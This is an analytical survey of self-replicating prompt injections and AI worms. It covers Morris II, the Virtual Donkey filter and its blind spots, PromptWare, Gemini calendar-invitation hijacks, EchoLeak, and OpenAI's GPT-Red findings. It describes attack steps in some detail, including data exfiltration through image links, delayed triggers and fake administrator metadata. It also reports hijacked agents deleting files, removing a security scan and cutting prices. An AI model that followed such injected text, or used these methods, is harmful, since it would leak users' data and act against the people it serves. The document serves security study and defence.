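The small number of stored emails again affects the result. When the assistant retrieves 20 of about 100 emails, a random email would be among them roughly 20% of the time. With 10,000 emails, that would fall to 0.2%, and the worm would depend much more on how closely its opening matched the new message. The one-in-five figure counts contaminated emails, each of which compromises a new assistant only if the recipient has one that stores it.

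Cohen and colleagues tested whether the worm's instructions could be copied repeatedly by passing them among the 20 employees in 50 random orders. At each hop, the model wrote an email with the previous one in its context. Copying and leaking succeeded more than 90% of the time up to the 11th hop, then declined to between 40% and 80% by the 20th, depending on context size. With a context of ten emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64% at the 20th hop. The researchers placed the malicious email in the context at every hop, so these figures don't account for the chance that the search never finds it.

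The leaked information was often wrong. In a separate test that asked only for email addresses, 26% of the addresses Gemini 1.5 Flash returned did not appear in its context when the context held ten emails. This rose to 37% with 100 emails. The model had often invented an address from a name in an old thread.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* fairly concludes that the work shows such a worm is feasible, not that one has spread through public email systems. Cohen and colleagues go further in the abstract of the 2025 conference version, reporting that each compromised client compromises 20 new ones within one to three days. At a success rate of one in five, that would take 100 generated emails, or 33 to 100 a day, all sent to different people with vulnerable assistants.

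### The arithmetic of spread

If each infected host infects more than one new host on average, the number of new infections rises each round, and if the average is below one, the outbreak dies out. The calculations here are illustrative and assume that all the chances are independent and that no assistant is infected twice.

For the stored message, let r be the chance that the search retrieves it, c the chance that the model copies it, n the number of replies and v the share of recipients with a vulnerable assistant. The average number of new hosts is

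R = n × r × c × v

If r = 0.4 and c = 0.6, the midpoints of the ranges for Gemini Pro with 20 to 30 emails in context, each reply has a 0.24 chance of carrying the worm, and ten replies produce 2.4 contaminated messages on average. The worm grows only if 2.4v is greater than 1, where v is the share of recipients who run a vulnerable assistant, so v must be more than about 42%.

The choice of ten replies is arbitrary, and the required share depends heavily on it. A malicious email can stay in the store for months, and after 30 replies the required share falls to about 14%. A stored worm can therefore spread slowly through a thinly connected population if nobody cleans the stores.

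For flow steering, suppose that the assistant forwards the message to four people at once, that 30% of them have a vulnerable assistant, and that the attack succeeds on 90% of those:

4 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.08

Each host produces slightly more than one new host, so the tenth round after the first has about 2.2 times as many new infections as the first. With three recipients instead of four, each host produces 0.81 new hosts, and with four recipients but an 80% success rate, it produces 0.96. The outbreak dies out in both cases. But each round is much faster than for the stored worm, which has to wait for people to write.

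Both assumptions are doubtful in a real office. Colleagues mostly write to the same few people, so many contaminated messages would go to assistants that already have the worm, which would slow its spread. Employees of one company also tend to use the same software, so the vulnerable share might be close to 100% inside the company and very low outside it. The worm could then infect nearly every assistant in one organisation but rarely spread to others.

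### The Virtual Donkey

The revised paper also proposes a defence called the Virtual Donkey, named after a weapon in the video game *Worms*. A self-replicating prompt has to appear in both the model's input and its output, so the Donkey compares the output with each email in the input, using three standard measures of text similarity. BLEU counts matching runs of words, ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words in the same order in both texts, and METEOR also gives credit for partial matches. The highest score on each measure goes to a small classifier, which estimates the probability that the output contains a worm. The check is fast and needs little computation because it makes no extra call to a language model.

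Cohen and colleagues trained and tested the detector on 10,000 generated replies, half of which contained the worm. In the best-known result, it caught every worm and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of harmless emails. When it raises an alarm, the user decides whether to send the email, although the researchers had earlier objected to relying on users.

They also tested the Donkey on worms and emails that it hadn't seen in training. The table gives results for the version with all three measures. The first two rate columns use the standard alarm threshold, a probability of 0.5, and the last uses whatever threshold was needed to catch every worm.

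| Test | Worms caught | False alarms | False alarms if it must catch every worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original worm | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Worm that makes the sender write like a cowboy | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Worm that adds a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Worm that advertises a supermarket | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Worms with 20 other override texts | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Original worm in Hillary Clinton's emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

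At the standard threshold, the Donkey did well on everything except the Clinton emails. It couldn't repeat its perfect score with few false alarms, because catching the last few worms would usually mean flagging about half of all harmless emails or more. Preventing an outbreak doesn't require a perfect score, though. If each infected host would otherwise infect 2.4 others, blocking 59% of contaminated emails brings the average below 1, although the emails that get through still leak data.

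All of these worms contained instructions for the model to copy them word for word, which is what the Donkey checks for. Cohen and colleagues say they didn't test it against attackers who adapt to it. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, came closer to such a test with a public successor called DonkeyRail. He planted instructions to do a harmless sum, in several wordings and formats, in a chain of three email agents. He counted an output as spreading only if the next two agents each did the sum with their own numbers, so that copying an old answer wouldn't count.

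With GPT-6 Luna, 19 of 72 outputs spread the instructions, and DonkeyRail missed eight of them. It also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies (36%), including every reply that correctly carried out a request to quote a text or reuse a template. Such requests made up half of the legitimate tasks, so the 36% doesn't estimate the rate for everyday mail, and DonkeyRail flagged none of the 48 ordinary acknowledgements. A stricter threshold performed worse, catching only one of the 19 spreading outputs and still flagging 15 legitimate replies. The instructions didn't spread at all with GPT-6.1 Sol, which suggests that the choice of model can matter more than the filter.

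Quotation is a problem for any filter of this kind, because the filter checks only the text, and two identical emails can differ in whether the user wanted the copying.

Cohen and colleagues rejected using a second language model as a judge because it was slow and expensive. Such judges are also less reliable with retrieved text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding retrieved documents changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases for models that check inputs and 8.4% for models that check outputs, and most of the changes were for the worse.

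### Would the Donkey notice the word "forward"?

Neither Cohen and colleagues nor Xiao tested the Donkey on flow steering, so we can only infer how it would perform. It would almost certainly miss the image attack, because the only sign of that attack in the model's output is a valid label with a few stock phrases, which come from the application's format, not the email. The Donkey would find almost nothing in common between the email and the output.

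The weights that Xiao published for DonkeyRail make it possible to put a number on this. If an output shares nothing with the emails in the input, all three measures are zero and the classifier's estimate is

σ(−7.573) ≈ 0.0005

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The alarm goes off at 0.5, a thousand times higher.

A developer could instead compare the outgoing email with the incoming one. A copy of the worm would match almost perfectly, but so would Anna's note about the seminar when the assistant correctly forwards it. The filter would flag every forwarded email, so it would be no more selective than asking Ben to approve each one.

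### Rephrasing the output

Cohen and colleagues proposed in the first version that the agent or the model's provider should rephrase every output, so that no part of the input survives in a form that affects the next model in the same way. They didn't test this. A faithful paraphrase keeps an instruction's meaning, which may be enough for the next model to follow it. In an earlier run of Xiao's experiment with GPT-6 Luna, six of 12 paraphrased versions of the planted instructions spread through two further agents, while none of the 12 unaltered versions did. This evidence is indirect, because Xiao reworded the instructions before sending them and didn't rewrite the agents' outputs, but it suggests that rephrasing alone would be unreliable.

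Rephrasing would also have drawbacks that nobody has measured in this setting. If a language model did the rewriting, every email would need a second model call, and the researchers rejected a judge because of that same expense. Rephrasing could also alter prices, quotations and legal wording that Ben needs to keep exact. It does nothing against flow steering, because the handler needs the exact label.

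### A store that doesn't update itself

The first version describes a store that takes in no new mail as the easiest way to stop the retrieval-based worm. Without line 5, the attacker's email is never in the store when Anna writes. Cohen and colleagues didn't test this either, but the reasoning is sound for replies to other people, provided the store was clean when the developer froze it. When the assistant answers the attacker, the attacker's email would still be in the prompt, and that reply could leak old mail. The defense also has a considerable drawback, because the assistant couldn't draw on last week's mail, which replies often depend on.

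As a compromise, the revised version suggests that the store accept only mail from approved senders, or only mail that the user has sent or answered. This would keep out a stranger's first message but would probably be less effective against later copies, because Anna receives hers from Ben, whom she knows, in answer to a question she asked him.

None of this would stop flow steering, because the assistant in the image experiment chose its label without looking at older mail. Freezing the store would at most have changed which contacts received the advertisement.

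## Agents that plan their own steps: the PromptWare study, Gemini and Copilot

To steer Ben's sorter, an attacker has to know its three labels. With an agent, the attacker can describe a goal instead, because the model works out which of its tools a request needs. For example, the attacker can send an email asking for Ben's Thursday meeting to be deleted without knowing the name of the calendar tool.

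How much this helps depends on the application. In one laboratory attack, the attacker didn't need to know anything about the software behind the chat window, but the people who attacked Google's and Microsoft's assistants still had to learn a lot about them.

### Writing the plan first

The laboratory attack comes from *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm*, which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi published in August 2024, five months after their first worm paper. They use the name PromptWare for an input that turns a model against the application it works for. Their targets were agents with a plan-and-execute architecture. An ordinary agent loop asks the model for one step at a time, whereas a plan-and-execute agent asks for the whole sequence at the start:

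```
1  plan = model(task + tool_descriptions + example_plans)
2  for step in plan:
3      results[step] = run(step.tool, step.arguments, results)
```

A tool can be an ordinary script, such as one that finds free dates in a calendar, or another call to the model, such as one that summarises a text. Each step can use the results of earlier steps, and some results determine whether the program moves on or goes back. Developers like this design because they don't have to write a routine for every possible request, and because the program can call the most expensive models less often.

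In the defence that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend, the agent fixes its steps before it reads anything from outside. Here, the task in line 1 already contains the attacker's message, so the message could influence the plan. Neither attack took advantage of this. The plans were much the same as they would have been for an ordinary message, and the harm came from what happened inside the steps.

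### An email that traps the assistant in a loop

The first test application was an email assistant. Its task was to read an email, find a date if the sender wanted a meeting, write a reply, check that the reply was safe, and send it. If the check failed, another tool rephrased the draft and returned it to the checker.

Cohen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew all this, from the application's source code or by tricking the application into revealing its prompts. The malicious email contained a meeting request, along with instructions for the model to begin every email it wrote with a copy of those instructions and to add a passage about American politics. The checker rejected the draft because of that passage. The rephrasing tool should have removed it, but the draft also contained the instructions, so the model wrote about politics again and the checker rejected the new version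 too.

This is a self-replicating prompt that copies itself from one model call to the next but never leaves Ben's assistant. Its payload is the text that keeps the draft from passing.

The attacker controlled the checker's verdict, which decides whether the program leaves the loop. The checker was right each time, and no unsafe email went out, but the assistant never finished its work and its owner paid for every extra call to the model. Fixing the plan in advance wouldn't have helped, because the loop was part of the plan. The researchers recommend limiting the number of calls, which would have helped. They call the loop infinite, which fairly describes the logic, but they don't report how many rounds it ran, what it cost or how often the attack worked.

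### An attack on a shop the attacker knows nothing about

In the second experiment, the attacker was a customer typing into a shop's chatbot, so the prompt injection was direct rather than indirect. The chatbot had one tool that wrote database commands in SQL, one that ran them and one that formatted the answer. Its prompt described a table of products and prices and a table of accounts with names, balances, addresses and phone numbers.

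The researchers sent a text to override the model's safeguards, followed by generic questions that didn't mention shops at all. After the override, the questions led the model through five further steps:

1. Work out what kind of application it is running in.
2. List what is valuable there.
3. List harmful actions that are possible.
4. Choose one.
5. Carry it out.

The attacker supplied little more than the goal of doing damage. The model inferred that it was working for a shop, evaluated several kinds of damage, and produced an SQL command that cut the price of every product by 10%.

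The model falsely listed credit card numbers, browsing histories and medical records among the data it could reach, although its two tables contained none of these. The attack still worked because the price column did exist.

The plan had the same three steps as for a customer looking for a watch under $200, and only the SQL command passed between the steps was different. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' distinction between an action and its parameters is hard to apply here because an SQL command is itself a small program. If a tool will run any SQL, the argument determines whether it looks up a price or changes one. A read-only database account would have stopped the attack.

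Cohen and colleagues expected this objection and replied that they wanted to show that a model could work through such a chain without knowing the application beforehand. They considered the database's own security a separate question. That is reasonable, but their evidence is therefore the command the model wrote rather than damage to a real shop. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because they built both applications themselves and the override was a familiar kind of role-play text that newer models resist much better.

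### Calendar invitations that steered Gemini

A year later, two of the three researchers showed similar attacks on products in everyday use. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web and on phones, and also Google Assistant. They ran the experiments on their own accounts and in their own homes.

In these assistants, a model called the orchestrator talks to the user, plans the work and gives tasks to specialised agents for the calendar, Gmail, smart-home devices and other apps on the phone. Google had built in two barriers. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent kept its working context private and returned only its output. But the calendar agent's output includes the titles of meetings, and strangers can write those. The attack runs as follows:

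1. The attacker sends Ben a calendar invitation with instructions in its title.
2. Ben asks what he has on this week. The calendar agent returns the titles, and the instructions enter the orchestrator's conversation.
3. The instructions tell the model to wait for a cue, such as a word of thanks.
4. Ben thanks the assistant. The orchestrator takes this as the cue and starts a different agent, for example the one that controls the windows in his flat.

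The attacker controls which agent starts next and what it is told. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain*, the attack is delayed because some agents can't change their plan once outside text has come in. Ben's next message starts a new plan, and by then the instructions are already part of the conversation. A rule that treats the text as untrusted would therefore have to apply for the whole conversation.

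The invitations named the agent that the researchers wanted to use, and some included Gemini's internal command for the tool. The researchers had therefore learned how Gemini refers to its tools, rather than relying on the model to work out which tool a goal required. An attacker needs to learn these names and commands only once, because the same invitation works against any number of people.

The paper describes 14 scenarios and reports experiments for 11. In these experiments, the assistant insulted the user, advertised an investment, deleted a meeting, opened the windows, and turned on the boiler and the lights. It also made the phone open a web page that revealed the phone's approximate location, download a file, and join a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. In the last two, it leaked the titles of six meetings and the subject of an email by putting them into a web address. The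 scenarios that opened other apps worked only on Android. For the remaining three scenarios, the researchers cite someone else's earlier work on disinformation and infer the phishing and worm scenarios from their other results.

The PromptWare study rated each scenario by combining the harm an attack would do with how likely it is, using a method adapted from a car-industry security standard. It then re-estimated the ratings assuming the assistant had a full set of defences.

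| Rating without defences | Scenarios | Estimated rating with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Opening windows, streaming video, leaking emails, worm | Medium |
| Very high | Leaking meetings, phishing | Medium |
| High | Abusive content, boiler, lights, location | Low |
| Medium | Advertising, deleting meetings, downloading a file | Very low |
| Low | Disinformation | Very low |

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats were high or worse, although ten out of 14 is 71%. The likelihood scores matter more, because they are close to the cut-off points. The method gives from 0 to 3 points for each of six factors, with more points for an easier attack. For equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and user interaction, most of the attacks score

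(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

and anything from 2.4 up counts as "very likely". With the defences in place, the researchers estimate

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17

which counts as "unlikely" because it is below 1.2. One more point on any factor would make the attacks "moderately likely" and raise the first two rows of the table from medium to high. Nobody had tested the defences when the researchers chose these numbers. The conclusion that risk would fall to medium or below is therefore a judgement about how much harder an attacker's work would become.

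The ratings also assume that the invitation is added to the calendar. That depends on the user's settings, which can allow invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded to the email. Nassi and colleagues think most people keep the default.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy fixes. In its reply, which the paper prints in full, Google says that it now asks users to confirm more kinds of sensitive action, handles suspicious web addresses more strictly and uses a classifier to filter out injected instructions. It says the defences worked when it reran the original attacks and many variations, but it gives no figures. It also calls the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded them on video.

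The confirmation step addresses flow steering most directly, because a user who has only said thank you has good reason to refuse a request to open the windows. Nassi and colleagues suggest a more selective version, in which the assistant works out what it would do with and without the outside text and asks the user only if the two differ. This would catch the malicious invitations, but it would also interrupt Ben whenever he asked the assistant to act on what an email says.

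The researchers never ran the worm. In their scenario, a compromised assistant leaks emails and contacts to the attacker's server, which then sends messages to those contacts. Because the copies come from the server, shutting it down would stop the spread. Morris II needs no such server, because the victims' own assistants send the copies.

### EchoLeak

The best-known attack of this kind on an office product involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. Aim Labs, the research team of the company Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public reports, without having reproduced it:

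1. The attacker emails an employee. The text reads like a business request to the recipient, so Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions doesn't flag it.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. The search adds the email to the model's input along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the email's instructions, picks out sensitive details and writes them into the web address of an image in its answer. Microsoft had a filter that removed outside links, but it missed this one because of its format.
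4. The chat window tries to load the image, and the request carries the details out. The browser allowed requests only to approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch outside pages and passed the request on to the attacker's server.

Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, and the attack didn't need it to call any tool for sending data. The attacker controlled the content of the answer, and the chat window made a network request when it displayed that answer. The chat window was in effect a handler, though its designers probably didn't see it as one, because displaying an answer seems harmless.

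*The Promptware Kill Chain* cites the programmer Simon Willison's rule that an attacker can steal data through a model if the application reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can communicate with the outside world. Copilot met the first two conditions by design, and loading images met the third. The model's part in the attack was comparatively simple. Most of the attacker's effort went into getting the data out past Microsoft's filters, which required detailed knowledge of the product.

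Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published the vulnerability record, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. EchoLeak could not spread, because it ended at the attacker's server and sent nothing to other assistants.

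EchoLeak wasn't zero-click in the strict sense, because the employee has to ask Copilot something that makes it retrieve the email. People usually describe it as zero-click, though, and the vulnerability record lists it as needing no user interaction. Nassi and colleagues had the same problem classifying attacks on Gemini and settled on "1/2-click", since people ask about their meetings every day.

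Reddy and Gujral also overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they call it the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft from a production system. Researchers had demonstrated a leak from Bing Chat in 2023, and *Trust No AI* (2024), by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes an earlier attack on Copilot. In that attack, a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, using characters the user couldn't see. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link, a step that EchoLeak eliminated. Microsoft learned of the earlier flaw in February 2024 and fixed it that July.

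Reddy and Gujral list many possible defences, including banning outside images in answers and having Copilot, by default, answer questions about internal matters only from internal sources. They also include a table of which defence stops which step. They mention their tests at one point but say elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so the table is based on reasoning rather than evidence. The reasoning about images seems sound, because a chat window that never contacts outside servers can't leak data by loading a picture, whatever the model writes.

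It wouldn't stop an agent that browses the web itself. In ShadowLeak, which researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, an email contained a hidden instruction for ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to search a connected Gmail account and visit a web address containing what it found. The agent made the request from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring tools might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. Here the attacker did control a tool call, since the agent chose which page to open.

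### Seven stages of an attack

In *The Promptware Kill Chain* (January 2026), Oleg Brodt, Elad Feldman, Bruce Schneier and Ben Nassi include these cases in a wider survey. They argue that the term "prompt injection" describes only how an attack gets in, and that many attacks now continue through several stages, as conventional malware does. They divide an attack into seven stages and record which stages each of 36 published attacks reached. The figures below are a tally of their entries.

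| Stage | What happens | Attacks | Share of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile instructions enter the model's input | 36 | 100% |
| Privilege escalation | The attack gets past a restriction on the model or application | 33 | 92% |
| Reconnaissance | The prompt makes the model explore the application | 1 | 3% |
| Persistence | The instructions remain available for later use | 17 | 47% |
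| Command and control | The attacker can send new instructions to the compromised assistant | 2 | 6% |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, applications or people | 11 | 31% |
| Actions on objective | The attack does its harm | 36 | 100% |

The PromptWare study's attack on a shopping chatbot is the only one that includes reconnaissance. No attack reached more than five stages. The paper's total for attacks with four or more stages is 21 in the abstract, 15 in the introduction and 22 in the table of results. The individual entries support 22, or 61%, and the 15 seems to cover only 2025 and 2026.

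Brodt and colleagues see a steady increase over time in the number of stages attacks reach. The average was 2.7 for the three attacks from 2023, 3.8 for the 12 from 2024, and 4.0 for the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. Most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 average is based on only three attacks.

The paper also finds that worms cover the most stages. Morris II and AgentHopper, the worm for coding assistants, reached five, and a third worm, which spread between the agents of one system, reached four. But a worm by definition moves to other systems, so it always reaches the lateral-movement stage, and three worms are a small sample for a ranking. Seven attacks that the paper doesn't class as worms, including the Gemini invitations, also reached five stages.

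The number of stages in an attack is a poor measure of its danger. EchoLeak is counted as persistent because its email stays in the mailbox until a search finds it, which is true of any stored email. Lateral movement means going from the calendar to another app on the same phone in the Gemini attack, but reaching other people's assistants in Morris II. The entry for the PromptWare study combines the email loop with the attack on the shop and lists a direct prompt as the way in, although the loop began with an email from a stranger.

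### A sample of published successes

The survey covers attacks that Brodt and colleagues call prominent or popular, but they don't explain how they chose them. Researchers rarely publish failed attacks, and a demonstration with an extra stage is easier to publish than a repeat of an old one. The increase since 2023 may therefore reflect what researchers found interesting and what new products could do, as well as any change in the threat. Nassi co-wrote the papers behind three of the entries, all coded at the maximum of five stages. The coding may well be fair, but someone without a stake in it should check it.

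The sample can show that an attack is possible on a particular product, but not how often such attacks succeed, because that requires counting the failures too. In one of the few cases with real losses, someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over about $47,000 in cryptocurrency in November 2024. The survey records this as a single successful attack with three stages, but according to a reference in the paper, it was the 482nd attempt.

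Four of the entries date from January 2026, and three of them involve assistants for office work. Reprompt used a link to take over a session with Microsoft's Copilot, which then kept fetching new instructions from the attacker's server. The attack on Notion AI worked because the application saved the model's edits before the user approved them, so the confirmation step came too late to prevent the leak.

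The third, ZombieAgent, comes closest to a worm in a deployed assistant. The security company Radware described it as a set of flaws in ChatGPT. The attack starts with an email or file sent to the victim and stores its instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, where they affect later conversations without needing to be retrieved by a search. The survey records it as self-replicating but classes it as an attack on enterprise software, not as a worm. Like EchoLeak and the Gemini invitations, it is a security researcher's demonstration, not an outbreak observed among users.

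## OpenAI's 2026 tests for injections that copy themselves

People designed the attacks described so far. In June 2026, OpenAI found that a language model could devise injections that copy themselves, and that OpenAI's own models would follow them. It published the finding on 25 September in *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. The company reported no case outside its training and evaluation environments. Antipov (2026), in *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду*, notes that the tools in these environments only simulate actions such as sending mail or deleting files.

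### How GPT-Red learns to attack

GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trains to find prompt injections that work on its other models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a method called self-play, in which the attacker and a varied group of defender models train at the same time. They use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it produces more of whatever earns a reward. One round runs as follows:

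1. The training program picks a task, such as answering an email, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks a place for the attack, such as the body of the email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as leaking an access key.
3. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender, sees how it responds, and revises them.
4. GPT-Red submits a final version. If this breaks the rules, for example by changing text that a real outsider couldn't reach, GPT-Red earns nothing.
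5. The defender does its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task.
6. The program updates both models.

The defender also has to finish the task, so it can't score well by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, simple attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find others. Early in training, it wrote crude orders to ignore previous instructions. Later, it wrote text that imitated the defender's reasoning, and defenders acted on this text as if they had produced it. Ye and colleagues independently found the same weakness in their work on role confusion.

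GPT-Red can change only one tool result or a few ordinary files, and it has black-box access to the defender. But it has an advantage over a stranger who emails Ben, because it usually sees the user's latest request before writing the attack.

For the September finding, OpenAI trained an attacker with the same kinds of goals, but also required the injection to make the target repeat it in an outgoing channel. This requirement turns an ordinary injection into what Cohen and colleagues had called an adversarial self-replicating prompt. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), many of the tasks involved connectors, which link an agent to services such as email and calendars.

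### An email, a spreadsheet and a Slack chain

In the first example, the user asked an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant and book a session for Thursday at 5 pm. The email asked for all replies to be in Spanish. It also asked for the reply to quote the whole message, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The agent, which ran on a research version of GPT-5.4-mini, replied in Spanish and quoted the whole message.

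The injection steered the language and content of the agent's reply, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would count as parameters of the action. It didn't change which action the agent took, because the user had asked for a reply. The agent copied the entire email, including the instruction to copy it.

Many mail programs quote the original message under every reply, so the injected text would be passed on even if the model didn't copy it. The attack would then only require the next model to follow the injection. But a reply goes back to the sender. The injection would reach new people only if others were on the thread, or if the assistant copied text from old mail into new mail, as assistants infected by the retrieval-based worm do.

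In the second, more harmful example, a user gave an agent, also based on GPT-5.4-mini, a dataset to turn into an Excel workbook and told it not to ask any follow-up questions. A fake system warning in the dataset led the agent to delete a folder of reports and then write the whole attack into a file. The injection steered the control flow, because nobody had asked the agent to delete the reports. The copy would do nothing until another agent opened the file.

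The third attack worked on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had used as the starting point for GPT-Red because it was the company's best model at the time. A message in the workplace chat service Slack led the agent to other messages that seemed relevant to its task. Each contained more instructions, which took the agent further from what the user wanted. Eventually the agent sent messages to recipients the attacker had chosen and reposted the injection.

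This injection steered both what the agent read and what it sent. A filter that checked only the first message might find nothing wrong, because the harmful request came later. The injection may also spread less widely, since the reposted message presumably works only on agents that can open the other messages too.

| Task | Model attacked | What the injection steered | What the agent copied |
|---|---|---|---|
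| Answer an email | GPT-5.4-mini (research version) | The language and content of the reply | The whole email, into the reply |
| Make a workbook | GPT-5.4-mini (research version) | An extra step, deleting reports | The whole attack, into a file |
| Work with Slack messages | GPT-5.5 | Which messages it read and to whom it wrote | The injected message, into Slack |

*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) credits GPT-Red with the whole finding and dates it to 27 June. According to a more detailed account by CBINEWS, a model trained like GPT-Red found the first two attacks, and GPT-5.5 found the third while running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. If that is right, a model that OpenAI had already released to customers could find such an attack without being specially trained for it.

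Cross also describes a case in which a fake note led an agent to remove a security scan from a build script. The note imitated the kind an agent keeps when it condenses a long session. Other injections copied themselves into code comments.

Morris II had already used self-copying injections in 2024, so OpenAI overstated their novelty when it said it published the finding because this type of attack was new. The newer part is that a model found the wording by itself, and that the injections worked on agents with far more tools than the 2024 email assistants had. The 2024 work went further in testing spread. Cohen and colleagues passed their text through 20 simulated employees, whereas Cross points out that each of OpenAI's published examples shows a single agent making a copy, with no second agent reading it. The examples support the claim in the post's title that such injections exist, but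 give little evidence of how often they would succeed or how far they would spread.

### GPT-Red's results from July

OpenAI had introduced GPT-Red on 15 July, two months before the post. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares the system with human testers on scenarios from a public competition in which people tried to hijack agents through content such as tool results. GPT-Red hadn't trained on these scenarios. Against GPT-5.1, it found a working attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human testers.

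Part of this gap comes from being able to test drafts on the defender. Wallace and colleagues gave the same job to GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. With a single try it did about as well as the people, and it did much better when it could test its drafts. GPT-Red, which could also test its drafts, did better still. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

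OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working system, a vending machine in its office that an AI agent runs as a small business. The company Andon Labs built the agent, which talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals:

- It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price the system allowed.
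- It made the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50.
- It cancelled another customer's order.

The attack used fake metadata indicating that the message came from a trusted administrator. This is application-flow steering in a live system, because a customer's message made the application change prices and orders without authority. The agent apparently relied on the message text to identify the sender, although Slack records the sender separately. OpenAI reported the flaws and said in July that new safeguards were in testing. The test involved only one machine in the company's own office, but it shows that an attack developed in a simulation can work on the real system.

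### What the failure rates count

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and published several failure rates for the new model. These rates range from zero to nearly 50% because the tests differ in where the attack appears, how hard it is, and whether the rate counts scenarios or attempts.

| Test | Model attacked | Attack succeeded in |
|---|---|---|
| Competition scenarios, GPT-Red attacking | GPT-5.1 | 84% of scenarios |
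| Competition scenarios, GPT-Red attacking | GPT-5.6 | Under 4% of attempts |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% of attempts |
| Strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks left out of training | GPT-5.6 | 11% to nearly 50% |
| Attacks that people wrote for the competition | GPT-5.6 | None |

The 0.05% figure is the least relevant to email because it covers only direct injections. The second row is a better guide for a stranger's email. The low average also obscures kinds of attack that are harder to resist. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning, so about 4% still got through. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2%.

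It is tempting to read the first two rows as a fall from 84% to under 4%, but they count different things. The first asks whether GPT-Red found any working attack in a scenario, and the second takes the average over all its attempts. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 4% chance of success, 50 independent attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success. The attempts aren't really independent, since some scenarios are harder than others, so this doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 would do as badly as GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues report steady improvement per attempt on the same measure from GPT-5.3 onwards, but that improvement can't be calculated by subtracting one percentage from the other.

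The fourth row comes from the hardest tests of indirect injection. OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also excluded from training some sets of tasks and every task in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks. Some of the failures may be grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say can prevent any model from reaching 100%.

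In the last row, which includes the researchers' correction of one grading mistake, GPT-5.6 resisted every attack that people had written for the competition. But they wrote those attacks against other models and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6.

### A small rate and thousands of messages

If the 0.05% success rate did apply to email, an attacker who sent 1,000 different injections would have a 39% chance of at least one success, and 10,000 would raise the chance to over 99%. At a 4% success rate, 100 messages would give a 98% chance. Sending email costs almost nothing, so even a very low success rate can be enough for an attacker who needs only one success, such as one leaked password.

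These calculations assume that each message succeeds or fails independently. That is reasonable for many different injections but not for one injection sent to many people, because assistants that run on the same model will often react to the same text in the same way. An average of 4% could mean that every injection works 4% of the time, or that 4% of injections work almost every time and the rest never do. The second case is much worse for users, because the attacker can open an account, test injections on it until one works, and send only that one. GPT-Red did much the same with the vending machine. The published averages don't show which case is closer to the truth.

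The tests with GPT-5.6 also left out safeguards outside the model, such as filters and requests for the user's approval. Wallace and colleagues say this makes the success rates higher than real attackers would achieve.

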